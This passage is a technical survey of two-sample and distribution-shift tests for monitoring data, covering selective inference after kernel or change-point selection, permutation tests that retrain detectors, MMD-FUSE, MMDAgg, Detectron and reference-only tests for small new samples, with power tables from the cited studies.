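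The paper's abstract states that the approach has more power than data splitting "regardless of its split proportion". That holds for the combined test in these experiments, but not for selective inference in general. In an appendix, Kübler and colleagues let each method choose a single kernel from the list. The selective test still did better in most cases, but on the digits with two kernels, choosing on 10% of the data and testing on 90% did slightly better. They suspected that V⁻ was sometimes very large, which would make the selective test too strict, but they left a proper analysis to later work. The power table supports their explanation. With two equally good statistics, the 10% split has 76% power and the selective test 44%. When only one statistic is any good, the split has 56% and the selective test 66%.

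The experiments also compared only tests based on the quick MMD estimate. With n observations per sample, this estimate averages n/2 independent groups, whereas the full MMD averages about n²/2 combinations of pairs. These combinations are uncorrelated when there is no shift, so the quick estimate has about √n times the standard deviation of the full one, or 14 times with 200 observations per sample. Even after half the data is given up, the full MMD on the remaining 100 observations has about one-seventh the standard deviation of the quick estimate on all 200. For weak shifts in small samples, avoiding the split in this way therefore loses far more power than splitting does. Kübler and colleagues recommend the quick estimate for very large samples, where computing time is the main constraint.

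Kübler and colleagues could not use the full MMD because it is not normally distributed when P = Q. Estimates from blocks or from random subsets of pairs are closer to normal than the full MMD and less noisy than the quick estimate, but they may need larger samples for the normal approximation to hold. Even the quick estimate is only approximately normal. Its simulated false alarm rates were close to 5% at fairly small sample sizes, but this depends on the data and the kernels. To check the rate on a given dataset, they suggest pooling the two samples, dividing the pool in two at random many times and counting the false alarms.

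The test also needs a fixed list of kernels. When a reviewer asked whether the method could extend to kernels built on learned representations, Kübler and colleagues replied that the selection event in deep learning is not yet well enough understood. Selection by gradient descent on a neural network cannot be described by a few linear inequalities. *DUAL* therefore splits the data again to learn its kernels, on the argument that good learned kernels gain more power than the smaller test sample loses. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) lists selective inference as one of several ways to avoid the split, alongside training on auxiliary data and aggregating tests over many kernels.

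### Change points

Selective inference is more useful when the data determine which hypothesis to test. For example, an engineer with a long series of scores may want to know when the scores changed and whether the change is real. An algorithm that finds the most likely change point will return one even if nothing changed, and an uncorrected test of the same series at that point is biased towards confirming it.

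*Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (Duy, Toda and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact correction for changes in the mean. The noise must be normal, with a covariance matrix that is known or estimated from other series without changes. The algorithm divides the series into segments so that the values within each segment vary as little as possible. For each change point it finds, the test then works as follows:

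1. Take the difference z between the averages of the segments before and after the change point.
2. Hold the part of the data that is independent of z fixed, and let z vary. The whole series now depends on a single number.
3. For each possible segmentation, write the total variation within segments as a quadratic function of z. The algorithm picks whichever segmentation has the lowest curve.
4. Find all values of z for which the observed segmentation has the lowest curve. These form one or more intervals.
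5. Compare the observed z with a normal distribution truncated to those intervals.

The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially, so comparing all the curves is impractical for long series. Duy and colleagues build the solution from shorter stretches of the series and discard any partial segmentation that is optimal for no value of z. They timed the method on series with up to 1,200 measurements and 59 changes.

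An easier calculation also fixes every intermediate step of the algorithm. This is called over-conditioning. It is valid, because it only makes the set of comparison data sets smaller, but it discards information. The price was high in a test on realistic DNA profiles of tumours, each with 60 measurements and two true changes. Power here means the share of correctly located changes that were significant, where "correctly located" allows an error of two positions:

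| Method | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal conditioning | 75% | 71% |
| Over-conditioning | 24% | 27% |
| Selective test for a simpler search algorithm | 33% | 32% |
| SMUCE, based on large-sample theory | 53% | 62% |

SMUCE also raised too many false alarms on short series and on correlated data, while the test of Duy and colleagues kept to the 5% level in both cases. Their test kept to that level under two non-normal noise distributions as well, but slightly exceeded it under a t-distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. The false alarm rate stayed under control when they estimated the variance from the tested series, conservatively using the largest variance of any segment.

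Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Inference for Changepoint detection by Recurrent Neural Network*, extend the approach to a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time. They train the network on series without changes and use it to predict the next few values of a new series. The algorithm smooths the prediction errors over time and reports the highest peaks as change points. The test compares the averages, or the slopes, of the series on either side of a peak, conditional on the algorithm reporting the same peaks. It again assumes normal noise with a known covariance matrix.

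### Anomalies flagged by neural networks

*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (Cao, Dang and Duy, 2026) applies the same idea to single observations. Deep SVDD is a neural network that learns to map normal observations close to a central point. It flags a new observation if its squared distance from the centre is at least a threshold, which Cao and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the distances in the normal training data. They then test whether a flagged observation really differs from the average of independent normal observations. The test statistic is the sum of the absolute differences over all D features.

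Conditioning on the flag requires knowing which inputs the network would have flagged, and this is possible because many networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU unit, for instance, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between the two cases, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. When the input moves along the line traced by z, the line crosses a finite number of such regions. Within each region, the squared distance from the centre is a quadratic function of z, and the flag corresponds to

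$$\kappa_2z^2+\kappa_1z+\kappa_0\ge\text{threshold}.$$

The method solves this inequality in each region and joins the solutions. It also keeps the signs of the D differences fixed so that the sum of absolute values is a linear function of the data. The p-value again comes from a normal distribution truncated to the resulting intervals.

The corrected test had a false alarm rate close to 5% in simulations and on ten real data sets, five of tables and five of product photographs. The uncorrected test raised far too many false alarms. Omitting the condition on either the signs or the flag also made the test invalid in the simulations. Over-conditioning on the region that contained the observed input kept the test valid but reduced its power on every data set.

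This 5% is a rate among flagged observations. If the detector flags 5% of normal observations and the test confirms 5% of those, one normal observation in 400 leads to a confirmed alarm. An operator who just wants to flag no more than 5% of normal observations does not need the second test, provided the detector's threshold is right for new data. The second test is useful when each flag triggers an expensive investigation.

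Following the line through the network takes the most computation, because it needs many passes for each flagged observation. Cao and colleagues wrote special graphics-card code for this, which was faster than a standard PyTorch implementation at every size they tried, from four to seven convolutional blocks and from 900 to 3,600 pixels. The advantage grew with the depth of the network. They cut each photograph into 100 patches of 30 × 30 pixels and tested the patches instead of the whole photograph, partly because a small defect makes little difference to the total over a whole image.

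The method requires normal observations to share one mean and have Gaussian noise with a known covariance matrix. For a patch of 900 pixels, that matrix has 405,450 distinct entries, which the analyst has to estimate from an additional set of normal data. The exact calculation also can't handle GELU activations, layer normalisation or standard self-attention, which rules out most transformers. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) presents a related method that compares an observation with a nearby normal one. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) presents another, for simpler, fully connected networks. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for selective inference with deep learning models.

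In the methods for recurrent networks and Deep SVDD, the analyst trains the network on separate data and freezes it before the test. The correction accounts for how the network selects a time or an observation to report, but not for how it was trained. If the network had also been trained on the tested data, the analyst would have to find every data set on which the entire training run would have produced the same detector.

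## Can permutation calibrate a detector that has used all the data?

A permutation test can correct for the training of a neural network, which selective inference cannot yet do. The analyst only has to repeat the training on shuffled labels.

### Retraining for every shuffle

A permutation test compares the values of one function across many labellings of the data. That function can be an entire training pipeline:

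1. Fix the complete procedure that turns labelled observations into a single number, including feature selection, tuning, training, the stopping rule and the final scoring.
2. Run it on the true labels to get T₀.
3. Shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again from scratch. Repeat this B times to get T₁, …, T_B.
4. Set p = (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of shuffles with a value of at least T₀.

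This is valid for the same reason as any permutation test. If P = Q, the true labelling has the same distribution as the random ones, and the same procedure computes the statistic for each. T₀ is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so p is at most α with probability at most α.

The proof places no condition on the procedure. In *MMD-FUSE*, Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) argue that kernel-testing researchers have underused this freedom. They also show that the false alarm rate is exactly ⌊(B + 1)α⌋/(B + 1) when there are no ties. With B = 199 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is exactly 5%.

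For each shuffle, the analyst must repeat every step that depends on the labels. If they tune a network on the true labels and only retrain it with those settings on the shuffled labels, the comparison unfairly favours the true labelling.

With 199 shuffles, the test needs 200 training runs. If one run takes ten minutes, that is about 33 hours on one machine, though the runs are independent and can run in parallel. The analyst can also stop once ten shuffles have matched or beaten T₀, because the final p-value will then be at least 11/200 and the test cannot reject at the 5% level. When there is no shift and no ties, stopping early reduces the average number of shuffles from 199 to about 39.

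The classifier can also be retrained after a sample split, but there is less reason to do so. Kim and colleagues explain that shuffling only the held-out labels tests whether one particular classifier beats chance, while shuffling before training tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does. They expect the two tests to differ little in large samples.

### Why a detector that memorises has no power

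The linear classifier that separated 400 X-ray images perfectly under any labelling has a training accuracy of 100% on the true labels and on every shuffle. These accuracies all tie, so p = 1 and the test never detects a shift, however large.

Milder overfitting has a milder effect. The earlier calculation for the best weighted combination of d base statistics shows how much power the search loses. Retraining raises the threshold from 1.645 to the 95th percentile of a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. The following table assumes a shift that the test would detect with 80% power if the analyst knew the right direction:

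| Directions searched | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1, known in advance | 1.645 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 60% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 33% |
| 100 | 11.15 | 12% |

The solution is to score each observation with a detector that has not trained on it. Cross-validation does this, at the price of 1,000 training runs for five folds and 199 shuffles. A random forest provides such scores without extra training, as Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, point out. A forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. About a third of the trees never see a given observation, and the majority vote of those trees is its out-of-bag prediction. The test then works as follows:

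1. Train a forest to predict the labels.
2. Compute the out-of-bag error rate separately for reference and new observations, and average the two.
3. Shuffle the labels, train a new forest and compute the same average. Repeat this for every shuffle.
4. Reject if the original error is among the lowest 5%.

The shuffles are necessary because the out-of-bag predictions share trees and training data, so their errors are not independent. The predictions can also be slightly biased. When the two samples are the same size, leaving out a new observation means the remaining data contain one more reference observation than new ones, which tilts the prediction towards the wrong label. The same bias affects every shuffle, so the permutation threshold accounts for it, but a binomial threshold would not.

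In one example, Hediger and colleagues drew 300 observations from each of two five-dimensional normal distributions that differed only in the correlation between the last two measurements. The test gave p = 0.0099, or 1/101, the smallest possible value with 100 shuffles. Fitting one forest to the original data and one to each shuffle requires 101 forests, or 50,500 trees at 500 trees per forest.

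*Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests* (2019) describes a procedure that needs less computation to test whether certain features help predict an outcome. It trains one forest on the original data and one on data in which the features carry no information, then shuffles the trees' predictions between the two forests. With 500 trees per forest, this requires training only 1,000 trees. However, trees from the same forest share a data set and tend to resemble each other, so the trees are not exactly exchangeable and the proof above does not apply.

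### Choices that ignore the labels

The analyst does not need to repeat training that ignores the labels, because shuffling the labels would not change the result. One example, noted earlier, is setting the bandwidth to the median distance between pooled observations. Others are computing features, or even training a whole network, from the pool without labels. Training once is then equivalent to retraining for every shuffle, so the same proof applies.

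Biggs and colleagues present this argument as the first formal justification for the median bandwidth, which had long been common practice, and note that it also justifies much richer choices. One example is an autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to compress and reconstruct observations. An analyst can train one on all the data and run a kernel test on the compressed observations without raising the false alarm rate.

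Training can still use the labels by accident. If the program processes the observations in file order, and the reference observations come first, the trained network depends on the labels. Shuffling the pool before training prevents this. Training also uses the labels if it stops when the network reconstructs the new observations well, or if it fits the network to the reference sample and then fine-tunes it on the new one.

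Badea and colleagues could have made the X-ray monitor's features label-blind by deriving the 64 summary numbers from the 2,000 reference images and the 200 new ones together. The fit would then have treated all 400 tested images alike, and the permutation test would have been exactly valid, but every check would have required a new fit.

Label-blind features may miss the shift because they capture the main variation in the data rather than the difference between the samples. With two samples of equal size, a mean shift of half a standard deviation raises the pooled variance in the direction of the shift by only about 6%. A method that keeps the directions with the most variance could easily discard that direction.

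The median bandwidth can fail for a similar reason. In one experiment, Biggs and colleagues used two-dimensional data with four clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1 and about 40 units from its neighbours. The shift changed the spread of one cluster. The median distance is about 40, and a Gaussian kernel with that bandwidth assigns a similarity of 0.999 to two points 2 units apart. The test can therefore hardly detect differences within a cluster, although its false alarm rate is correct.

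### MMD-FUSE

The simplest way to use several bandwidths in one test is to take the largest MMD over all kernels and recompute that maximum for every shuffle. This is valid, but *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) notes that the maximum rises as the analyst adds kernels, whether or not they are relevant. Kernels with different bandwidths also give MMD values on different scales, so one kernel may determine the maximum just because its values vary more.

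MMD-FUSE replaces the maximum with a soft maximum of rescaled values. For r kernels with equal weight, the statistic is

$$\mathrm{FUSE}=\frac1\lambda\log\left(\frac1r\sum_{k=1}^{r}\exp\left(\lambda\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}_k^2}{\sqrt{N_k}}\right)\right).$$

N_k is the sum of the squared similarities k(zᵢ, zⱼ)² over all pairs of different pooled observations, divided by n(n − 1). It doesn't depend on the labels, so the program computes it once per kernel. As λ goes from very small to very large, the formula moves from the average to the maximum. Biggs and colleagues set λ to √(n(n − 1)), which is roughly the sample size.

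The soft maximum is larger when more kernels have large values. Suppose there are 20 kernels, and λ times the rescaled MMD² is 6 for one kernel and 0 for the others. Then λ times the FUSE statistic is 3.05. It is 4.6 if five kernels have the value 6, and 6 if all 20 do. An ordinary maximum would be 6 in all three cases.

The kernels can depend on the pooled data. Biggs and colleagues used Gaussian and Laplace kernels, with bandwidths spread evenly between half the 5th percentile and twice the 95th percentile of the pooled distances. Ten bandwidths were enough in their experiments. After choosing the kernels, the analyst computes the statistic for the true labels and for each shuffle, and rejects if the value for the true labels is in the top 5%.

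For kernels fixed in advance, and under mild conditions, the test misses a shift with probability at most β if at least one kernel satisfies

$$\mathrm{MMD}_k^2(P,Q)>\frac{C\kappa}{n}\left(\frac1{\beta^2}+\log\frac1\alpha+\log r\right).$$

Here κ is an upper bound on the kernels and C is an unspecified constant. Searching over r kernels adds log r to the bracketed term, so the term grows slowly with r. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, going from 10 kernels to 1,000 raises it from 30.3 to 34.9, or by 15%. The increase is smaller if several kernels detect the shift. The condition is sufficient, so it does not give the test's actual power.

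The theory also doesn't explain why removing the rescaling noticeably lowers power in practice, since the version without it has a similar guarantee. Biggs and colleagues list this as an open question. Other researchers have reused the method. For example, *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) applies the soft maximum to a normalised form of the MMD.

### MMDAgg

*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) introduced another way to combine kernels, called MMDAgg. It runs a separate test for each kernel and raises an alarm if any of them rejects, with stricter thresholds to control the overall false alarm rate:

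1. Choose r kernels and give each a positive weight w_k, such as 1/r, so that the weights add up to at most 1.
2. Compute the MMD for every kernel on the true labels and on a first set of shuffles.
3. For a trial value u, set each kernel's threshold so that a share u·w_k of its shuffled values exceeds it.
4. On a second set of shuffles, count how often at least one kernel exceeds its threshold. This share estimates the overall false alarm rate for that u.
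5. Find the largest u for which the share is at most α. Bisection does this by trying the midpoint of an interval, moving up if the share is at most α and down otherwise, and repeating on the remaining half.
6. Raise an alarm if any kernel's MMD on the true labels exceeds its final threshold.

All kernels must use the same shuffles, because this preserves the correlation between their statistics.

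The validity proof is simplest for a variant with one set of B shuffles. For each of the B + 1 labellings, including the true one, the test computes a p-value for every kernel by ranking that labelling's MMD among all B + 1. It then divides each p-value by the kernel's weight and keeps the smallest result for each labelling. Every labelling goes through the same calculation, so when P = Q the true one is equally likely to take any rank, and rejecting when its result is among the lowest 5% is valid. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* proves that the version with two sets of shuffles also controls the false alarm rate in finite samples.

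#### Comparison with Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction runs each of r tests at level α/r. This is always valid but wastes power when the tests are correlated, because correlated tests tend to raise their false alarms together. Take six normally distributed statistics, one of which would have 80% power on its own. The following table gives the power of that statistic under a joint correction, ignoring any help from the other five:

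| Correction | Correlation between statistics | Level of each test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Any | 0.8% | 54% |
| Joint | 0 | 0.9% | 54% |
| Joint | 0.5 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Joint | 0.9 | 2.3% | 69% |
| Joint | 1 | 5.0% | 80% |

MMD statistics for neighbouring bandwidths are usually strongly correlated, so the gain can be large. The analyst does not need to know the correlation, since the shuffles reproduce it. The same correction works for a mixed set of detectors, such as several kernels and a random forest, as long as the analyst retrains the forest for every shuffle.

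#### The minimax guarantee

How small a shift a kernel test can detect depends on the bandwidth, and the best bandwidth depends on how smooth the difference between the two densities is. Let s measure this smoothness, d the number of dimensions and N the total sample size. If s were known, the smallest difference that any test could reliably detect would shrink in proportion to N^(−2s/(4s+d)). MMDAgg does not need to know s, and it detects differences of order

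$$\left(\frac{N}{\ln\ln N}\right)^{-2s/(4s+d)}.$$

The test therefore achieves the best possible rate up to an iterated logarithm, ln ln N. The factor appears because the test searches about ln N bandwidths, each half as large as the last, and the penalty for searching grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 400 observations, ln ln N is about 1.8, which increases the smallest detectable difference by about 21% for s = 1 in two dimensions.

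The guarantee is weak in high dimension. With smoothness s = 1 and 64 dimensions, doubling the sample reduces the smallest detectable difference by only 2%. This limit applies to every test for this class of shifts, but a test can do much better if the data have more structure than smoothness alone.

MMDAgg needs more shuffles than MMD-FUSE, which has only one statistic to calibrate. With 20 kernels, each test may run at a level as low as 0.25%, and estimating the threshold for that level takes at least several hundred shuffles. But when MMDAgg raises an alarm, it also shows which kernels exceeded their thresholds, and the bandwidths of those kernels indicate the scale of the shift.

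### Other ways to combine statistics

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, combine the full MMD estimates from several kernels into a vector M and compute

$$T=M^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}M,$$

where Σ̂ estimates the covariance matrix of M when there is no shift. T is the squared Mahalanobis distance of M from zero, a distance that allows for differences in scale and for correlation. The Wald test has the same form, and both share the drawback that strongly negative estimates count as evidence of a shift.

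When the statistics from two kernels are highly correlated, the correlation adjustment makes the test more sensitive to shifts that affect them differently than to shifts that raise both equally. This is because highly correlated statistics seldom differ much by chance. For two statistics with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the values 2 and 2 give T = 4.2, but 2 and 1 give T = 7.4. MMD-FUSE would favour the case where both are high.

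Chatterjee and Bhattacharya calibrate T with a multiplier bootstrap, which simulates the null distribution by putting random normal weights on a centred kernel matrix. The bootstrap was faster than shuffling, but it guarantees the false alarm rate only in large samples. A permutation test would make the guarantee exact, but the analyst would have to recompute Σ̂ for every shuffle or estimate it from the pooled data, because the original formula uses only the reference sample.

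The tests in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* vary the measure of difference as well as the kernel. An f-divergence is the average over Q of a convex function f of the density ratio P/Q, and different functions emphasise different parts of this ratio. The method estimates the ratio on one part of the data with a kernel formula, using a regularisation parameter to keep the estimate smooth, and computes the divergence on the rest. The method repeats both steps for each shuffle, so it retrains under permutation. This is computationally practical because a closed formula replaces gradient descent.

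For each divergence, a soft maximum combines the bandwidths and regularisation levels, as in MMD-FUSE. f-Agg then uses MMDAgg's joint correction to combine the divergences. It uses several because no single divergence did best in all the experiments. The MMD, for instance, was best for smooth differences but often missed a small, narrow bump in an energy spectrum that a test based on the chi-squared divergence detected more reliably.

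Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, who developed these tests, prove that power approaches 100% as the samples grow, under smoothness conditions on the density ratio. But their finite-sample guarantee is weak. Even in the most favourable case, the smallest divergence it covers shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the sample size, so halving that divergence takes 64 times as much data.

### Detectron

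An analyst can also calibrate a learned detector by repeating its training on fresh reference samples instead of shuffling labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses this approach in Detectron, a test for changes in the inputs that might make a deployed classifier unreliable.

Detectron trains further classifiers of the same type as f to predict the labels of the original training data but disagree with f on the new, unlabelled observations. These two goals conflict if the new data resemble the training data. If the new data lie in a region that the training data do not cover, a classifier can change its predictions there without losing accuracy on the training data. A high rate of disagreement is therefore evidence of a shift.

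For a classifier g that gives class c the probability g_c(x), the disagreement loss on a new observation x is

$$\tilde\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\ne f(x)}\log g_c(x),$$

where N is the number of classes. With two classes, this is the usual loss with the label flipped. With more, it is smallest when g rules out f's answer and spreads the probability evenly over the others. The full objective adds the usual loss on the training data to λ times the disagreement loss on the new observations, with

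$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\text{number of new observations}+1}.$$

With 50 new observations, disagreeing on all of them counts 50/51 as much as one additional correct answer on the training data. This calculation is based on right and wrong answers, but the actual loss is continuous, so the training data has only approximate priority over disagreement. Ginsberg and colleagues also stop training if accuracy on validation data falls by more than 5%.

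The test has the following steps:

1. Divide the reference data into a training part, a validation part and an unseen part. Train f on the first two.
2. Draw a random sample from the unseen part, equal in size to the new sample.
3. Train a classifier to disagree with f on this sample. Remove the observations on which it succeeds and train another on the rest, up to five in total.
4. Record the share of observations on which at least one classifier disagreed.
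5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 calibration rounds.
6. Do the same once with the new sample, and raise an alarm if its disagreement rate exceeds the 95th percentile of the calibration rates.

A second version of the test measures how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are, and calibrates this in the same way.

Detectron computes its statistic on the same new observations it trains on, so it has to avoid memorising them, just like a classifier scored on its own training data. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained for too long, the disagreement rates for shifted and unshifted samples both approached 100%, and the difference between them disappeared. In an experiment with 100 images per sample, the difference was largest after about 50 training batches. The full test can take up to 505 training runs, but each starts from the deployed classifier and can be short.

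If P = Q and every calibration round used its own fresh sample, the 101 disagreement rates would be exchangeable and the ranking argument would apply. The threshold would still be slightly too low, because without ties a new rate exceeds the 95th of 100 ordered calibration rates with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. Using the 96th reduces this to 5/101, just under 5%. In small samples, ties make the test more conservative, because the rule requires the new rate to be strictly higher.

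With 50 new observations, drawing a fresh sample for each of 100 rounds would take 5,000 reference observations that f has never seen. These do not need labels, because the disagreement loss uses only f's predictions. If they came from f's training data, which the classifiers have to predict correctly, the classifiers would seldom disagree with f on them. The calibration rates would then be too low and false alarms too frequent.

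The algorithm saves data by drawing all its samples from one unseen pool. With a pool of 500, two samples of 50 share five observations on average. The false alarm rate also depends on how well the pool represents P. Adding the new sample to the pool and drawing the calibration samples from the mixture would make the procedure an exact permutation test. But the analyst would then have to run all 100 rounds after the new data arrive, whereas Detectron can complete them before deployment.

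## What can be done when only a few new observations arrive?

Monitoring usually involves a lot of reference data and very little new data. A hospital may have thousands of archived X-rays but only 20 from a newly installed scanner, and its engineers want to detect any shift before the next thousand arrive. Splitting those 20 images between training a detector and testing for a shift leaves too few for either. The detector can instead learn from other sources, such as the reference data, the deployed model or earlier shifts.

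### Why more reference data is not enough

If a fixed score has a standard deviation of 1, the difference in its mean between n reference and m new observations has a standard error of √(1/n + 1/m). With 20 observations in each sample, this is 0.32. Unlimited reference data would reduce it to 0.22, but using half of the new observations for training would raise it back to 0.32, cancelling the entire gain from the extra reference data.

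Having few new observations also makes the detector harder to train. Suppose each of the 20 new X-rays is a list of 64 uncorrelated numbers with variance 1, and the images have shifted by one standard deviation in a single direction. An analyst who knew the direction and had unlimited reference data would detect the shift more than 99% of the time. If the analyst instead estimates the direction from half of the new images and tests on the other half, power is about 16% with 20 reference images. Unlimited reference images raise it only to about 33%, because the noise from the new images, ten in each half, remains.

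Severe imbalance also causes problems for classifiers, because a network trained on 1,000 reference and 20 new observations can get a low loss by nearly always predicting "reference". In *From Imbalance to Evidence*, Zhou and Yu (2026) simulated the classifier two-sample test without a shift and found that its statistic no longer followed the normal distribution when the sample sizes were very unequal. The test became too conservative and lost power.

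Their remedy splits both the reference sample and the new sample into a training half and a held-out half. It then cuts the reference training half into blocks about as large as the new training half. A separate classifier trains on each block together with the same new training half. All the classifiers score the same held-out data, and a rule for exchangeable p-values combines their p-values into one. The procedure is then repeated with the training and held-out halves swapped, which gives a second combined p-value. The final p-value is three times the lower of the two or 1.5 times the higher, whichever is smaller.

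With 2,000 reference and 40 new observations, this takes 50 blocks and 100 training runs. The combination rule is strict. If all 100 p-values were 0.005, the combined p-value would be about 0.055. Zhou and Yu still report that the method had more power than competing tests in most of their severely imbalanced settings. But each classifier trains on only half of the new sample, and the guarantee on false alarms holds only as both samples grow, so it offers little assurance for a handful of new observations.

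### Learning from the reference sample alone

The test in *LOTTERY* does not train on new observations at all:

1. Divide the reference sample into a training part, a calibration part and a hold-out part.
2. Use the training part to build several scores, each of which assigns a number to any observation.
3. Standardise each score with its mean and standard deviation on the calibration part.
4. Average each standardised score over the m new observations, square the averages, and add them up with weights.
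5. Pool the new observations with the hold-out part, draw many random groups of m from the pool, and compute the same statistic for each group. Raise an alarm if the statistic for the actual new sample is in the top 5%.

If a_f is the standardised version of score f, and w_f is its weight, the statistic for new observations y₁, …, yₘ is

$$T=\sum_f w_f\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_f(y_j)\right)^2.$$

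There are four families of scores:

- The kernel similarity κ(x, v) between an observation x and a reference observation v, for several choices of v from the training part.
- The squared Mahalanobis distance of x from the training mean, (x − μ̂)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(x − μ̂), where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training part.
- The average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours in the training part.
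- The local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around x's neighbours with the density around x. It is high when x lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

As with sample splitting, the false alarm rate is at most 5% for any sample size because neither the hold-out part nor the new sample influences the scores or weights. In the X-ray monitor of Badea and colleagues, the fitting and test images overlap. The separate hold-out part avoids this overlap and uses up only reference data.

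#### How the weights work

The weight of a score is its sensitivity divided by its instability. To measure sensitivity, the procedure slightly perturbs the calibration observations and records how much the average standardised score changes. To measure instability, it draws random groups of m calibration observations and computes the variance of their average scores. The weight includes sensitivity because a nearly constant score would look very stable but detect nothing.

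By this definition, however, instability hardly differs between scores, because standardisation has already given every score a variance of 1 on the calibration part. The average of m values of any score therefore has a variance of about 1/m. The weights must then depend almost entirely on sensitivity, and they may favour shifts that resemble the artificial perturbation. Even so, in one experiment with 50 new observations, the weights raised power from 66% to 82%.

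#### False alarms and power

The main experiments in *LOTTERY* used two kinds of data. One was a mixture of two-dimensional normal clusters on a grid, where the shift altered the clusters. The other was photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The new photographs contained tiny changes designed to make a neural network misclassify them, and every test used features from that same network. Each power estimate is an average over ten trials of 100 sample pairs each. "Best other test" is the most powerful of six alternatives in that setting, three of which split the new sample.

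| Data | Reference observations | New observations | Power, reference-only test | Power, best other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 100 | 50 | 8% | 12% |
| Clusters | 500 | 50 | 58% | 19% |
| Clusters | 4,000 | 20 | 52% | 12% |
| Clusters | 4,000 | 50 | 82% | 23% |
| Clusters | 4,000 | 200 | 99.9% | 92% |
| Photographs | 100 | 2 | 81% | 15% |
| Photographs | 100 | 4 | 97% | 52% |
| Photographs | 100 | 10 | 100% | 95% |

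The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% for every size of new sample. More reference data helped the reference-only test a great deal, because it learns from that data. On the cluster data, with only 100 reference observations to split three ways, it did slightly worse than MMD-FUSE.

With four new photographs, the deep-kernel test had 21% power and a classifier test had 7%. An ordinary MMD test with the median bandwidth came second to the reference-only test, with 52% power. Like the reference-only test, it uses all the new observations for testing. Much of the reference-only test's advantage over learned tests therefore comes from not splitting the new observations, and the rest comes from better scores. When the features came from a different network, the reference-only test had 69% power with four photographs, and the best alternative had 16%.

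The reference-only test loses its advantage when the shift is obvious. On simulated particle collisions with 200 reference observations and two new ones, it had 100% power, but so did three learned tests that split the new sample, leaving one new observation for training and one for testing.

### Using the deployed model's outputs

A deployed classifier has already learned from reference data, so the analyst can use its outputs as features. Rabanser and colleagues did this with image classifiers that give ten probabilities for each image, one per class. They compared the reference and new samples on each probability with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and applied a Bonferroni correction to the ten p-values. Because the classifier trained on separate images, the test can use the entire new sample.

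They compared this with a classifier two-sample test, which had to spend half of the new sample on training its classifier, known as a domain classifier. The shifts included noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class, at various strengths and in various proportions of the new sample. The following table gives the share of shifts that each method detected, averaged over handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs:

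| New images | Ten probabilities | Predicted class only | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 50 | 47% | 12% | 11% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 21% |
| 500 | 65% | 40% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% | 67% |

The domain classifier was weakest with few images, partly because it has to train on them and partly because testing accuracy reduces each score to a right or wrong answer. When Rabanser and colleagues made a similar reduction by keeping only the deployed model's predicted class (middle column), the detection rate with 100 images fell from 47% to 22%, although neither version required training on new images.

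Features can be useful without training. An MMD test on the outputs of an autoencoder with random weights detected 43% of shifts from 100 new images.

### Learning from earlier shifts

An organisation that has monitored its data for years may have examples of past shifts, such as a change of scanner or a new patient population. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, used related pairs of samples like these to learn kernels. They proposed two methods:

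- Meta-KL learns a starting point for the deep kernel's parameters, chosen so that a few steps of gradient ascent on a small new training sample lead to a powerful kernel.
- Meta-MKL trains a separate deep kernel for each earlier pair. It then uses the new training sample only to choose the weights for an average of these kernels.

Both methods still split the new sample, but Meta-MKL needs to learn only a few weights instead of a whole network. Liu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the power ratio J = MMD²/σ of its kernel falls short of the best possible value by at most

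$$2(\gamma+\xi_n+\xi_m).$$

Here γ is the largest difference in J, over all kernels in the class, between the new task and the most relevant earlier one. The error in learning a kernel from the n observations of the earlier task is ξₙ, and the error in learning the weights from m new observations is ξₘ. More data from the earlier task reduces ξₙ but can't reduce γ, so the method depends on an earlier task with a sufficiently similar shift.

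In the main experiment, the task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect a new test set in the same way. The related tasks came from CIFAR-10 itself and consisted of telling apart 100 images from each of two classes, such as cats and trucks. Every method could train on 100 images from each of the two data sets:

| Test images per data set | Classifier accuracy | Deep kernel | Meta-KL | Meta-MKL |
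|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% | 10% | 25% | 28% |
| 500 | 6% | 22% | 67% | 73% |
| 900 | 6% | 42% | 96% | 97% |

The extra CIFAR-10 images explain only part of the gain. When the ordinary deep kernel was trained on the same images as the other methods, but without the division into classes, its power with 900 test images rose from 42% to 75%.

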